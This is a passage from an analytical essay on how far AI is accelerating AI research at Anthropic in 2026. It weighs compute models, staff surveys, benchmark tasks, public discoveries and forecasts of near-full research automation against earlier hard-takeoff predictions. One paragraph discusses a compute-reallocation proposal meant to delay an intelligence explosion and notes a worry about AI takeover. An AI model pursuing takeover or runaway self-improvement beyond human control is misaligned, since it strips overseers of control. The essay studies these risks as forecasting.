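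The squaring has the largest effect on the result, and it assumes that computing power for experiments has grown no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this assumption. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. METR's finding about training compute doesn't exclude this, because a company can increase its computing power for experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. Tadepalli uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

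software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles research compute. The extra labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Together they double progress, because the exponents add up to 1. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration.

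The table compares the uplift needed to double overall progress under each assumption about research compute. It leaves out Cotra's final adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Software's share of earlier progress | How much faster software must improve | Uplift if research compute grows as before | Uplift if research compute rises with the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9-fold | 3-fold |
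| 67% | 2.5 times | 6.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 80% | 2.25 times | 5.1-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 4.5-fold | 2.1-fold |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than five times as many as GPT-4, which was released in 2023. Public estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan's account points to the lower rows of the table, and so to a smaller uplift than Cotra's ninefold upper figure. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Tadepalli's argument.

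Algorithmic progress of this kind may still depend partly on growing computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. But some methods work better in larger training runs. If the company used its new methods in a run the size of its 2025 run, 10^25 operations, the gain might be only 2.5-fold. Only this smaller gain would count in an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, so the usual calculation overstates the growth rate of efficiency by about 30% in this example. Davidson thinks the real distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing power grows little in that time.

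Tadepalli's argument becomes less plausible if the uplift is large. With a tenfold uplift, Anthropic would have had to raise its research compute tenfold beyond the existing trend, while the world's total AI computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. With a twofold or threefold uplift, it could have taken the chips from other uses. So either AI has multiplied labour many times over while the chips have lagged behind, or the uplift is modest and the chips have roughly kept up. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how much computing power went to research in each quarter since 2024. The allocation of computing power is one of three measures that the company has begun to share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

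METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could also both be right, because they may measure different things. If Anthropic bought or reassigned the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also led to the acceleration that came from those chips. But a takeoff within days or weeks would have to run on existing chips, so Tadepalli's 44% is the better guide to how much AI could speed up research in that case.

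### Code, staff surveys and research tasks

Anthropic has also published more direct figures on its own work in *When AI builds itself*. It reports that the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and had reached eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

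Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies an uplift of more than twofold from coding agents alone, if a line of code is worth as much as before and standard economic models apply. Others at METR disagree. More code also takes longer to check, and Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

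In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could work, meet and think four times as fast. The post describes an uplift of that size as very unlikely.

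The results of such surveys also depend heavily on what they ask. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People may spend the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged the company's staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff report therefore gives little support to Cotra's tenfold estimate.

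Tests on fixed tasks avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so this result doesn't mean that Claude can make real training runs 52 times as fast. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows a very large improvement in less than a year.

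In another experiment, agents running on Claude studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

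Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model like this can catch a good researcher's mistakes, but if it made the decisions itself, it would miss many of the researcher's best ones.

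According to Bot Mutiny, METR also concluded in the autumn that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

### Discoveries in public

If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries outside the AI companies should also be arriving faster. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* found a sharp acceleration in one field, a probable one in another and none in the field closest to AI research.

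The clearest change was in computer security. Researchers reported 6 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in 2025, and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of those 39. In mathematics, monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But more papers need not mean more discoveries, and AI had helped to solve only three problems from the well-known lists that METR checked.

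METR also looked at seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, and none had clearly sped up by August. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. In the speedrun for the small language model nanoGPT, training time had fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but AI's five contributions accounted for a fairly small share of that progress.

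METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", because AI companies have announced many efficiency gains that their own systems found. People may have spent far more on using AI to look for vulnerabilities. Companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited how much its public model Fable 5 helps with developing frontier AI. If so, progress could be fast inside the companies even though it looks slow in public.

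### Naam's objection and the November forecasts

A doubling of the pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, and even stronger to run away. That puts it at 10% to 20% of the necessary strength, compared with the roughly 60% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated in July. Naam still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

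Naam published this in September and also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is strong evidence against the second claim. Naam's estimate of the feedback is harder to dismiss. Naam argues that just keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and if Tadepalli is right, a large part of Anthropic's acceleration came from such an increase in resources. An acceleration that needs ever more chips could be fast and still stop when the supply of chips stops growing.

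The assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In February, a simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, had projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. By November, Benjamin Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, which is earlier than most outside projections, including *AI 2027*.

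Members of that team, now at the AI Futures Project, were by then working on how to slow AI development. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, let auditors verify the figures, and move chips from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027, with a 15% cap, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to reach a more durable agreement. The proposal would work better if Tadepalli is right, because capabilities research would then depend more on the chips it would lose.

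Anthropic's public position also moved. In an August report, it described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met the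 threshold.

These extrapolations deserve less weight than the measurements behind them, because they depend on AI taking over the remaining work as quickly as it took over the coding and the experiments. The remaining work is mostly choosing what to investigate and which results to trust, and Claude still did worse at this than researchers at their best.

### How the predictions have fared

The long build-up that the slow-prologue view requires did happen. People worked on AI for about seventy years before AI did much of the research on its successors. Large teams built the systems that finally did so, using enormous numbers of chips and training runs that lasted months. Engineers at Anthropic produced code at the same rate in 2024 as in 2021, when the company had no chatbot to help them. This history counts against the early picture of seed AI, in which a program starts with very little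 intelligence and rewrites itself up to human level. It also counts against the lone programmer with one brilliant idea, at least as the way AI first came to speed up its own development.

Premise 2, that AI does little for AI research until it is a competent researcher, has fared much worse. Suppose that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, METR's figure for all developers, and that AI accounts for only 44% of the increase. AI would still be adding about 18% to the pace of progress, hundreds of times the effect in the search-engine example, before it can take over the most important parts of the work. Christiano predicted that AI would speed up its own development slightly, then significantly, then radically, and the first two stages fit what happened. The premise did hold for a while, however. In 2024, AI was making little difference to Anthropic's output of code, but within two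 years that output had risen eightfold. Although the build-up was gradual, most of it happened in less time than many governments need to pass a law.

Yudkowsky's expectations in *Hard Takeoff* have a mixed record. In 2008 he expected the real explosion to start once an AI could rewrite both its own code and a standard AI textbook. Claude now writes most of the code Anthropic uses to build its successors, and AI can produce a textbook, yet progress has only roughly doubled in speed, and no explosion has followed. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he meant an AI able to improve on the textbook's ideas. On that reading, the condition is close to premise 1, and AI has not clearly met it.

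The claim that outsiders would miss the build-up has some support. Much of the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic comes from unreleased models, the public record of better algorithms showed little acceleration in August, and the company redacted most of what METR found most informative. But insiders could see the signs, and enough of them became public in 2026 to change forecasts before any takeoff. A build-up that gives even the developers no warning would require a different kind of system.

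Byrnes predicts that a brain-like method will go from useless to superhuman within two years, which remains untested. He never thought that language models would become superintelligent, so their gradual progress is not evidence against his prediction. For the same reason, nobody knows whether a radically more efficient design would suddenly let existing chips run an enormous number of AI researchers.

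Premise 4 is also untested, because no AI can yet do all the work of a research team. The absence of a hard takeoff by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against people who expect one only after an AI can do that. A single year of faster progress also cannot show what comes next, for the reason Ord gives about measurements over a limited period. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if the rate doubles again each year, they will bring 28 years' worth.
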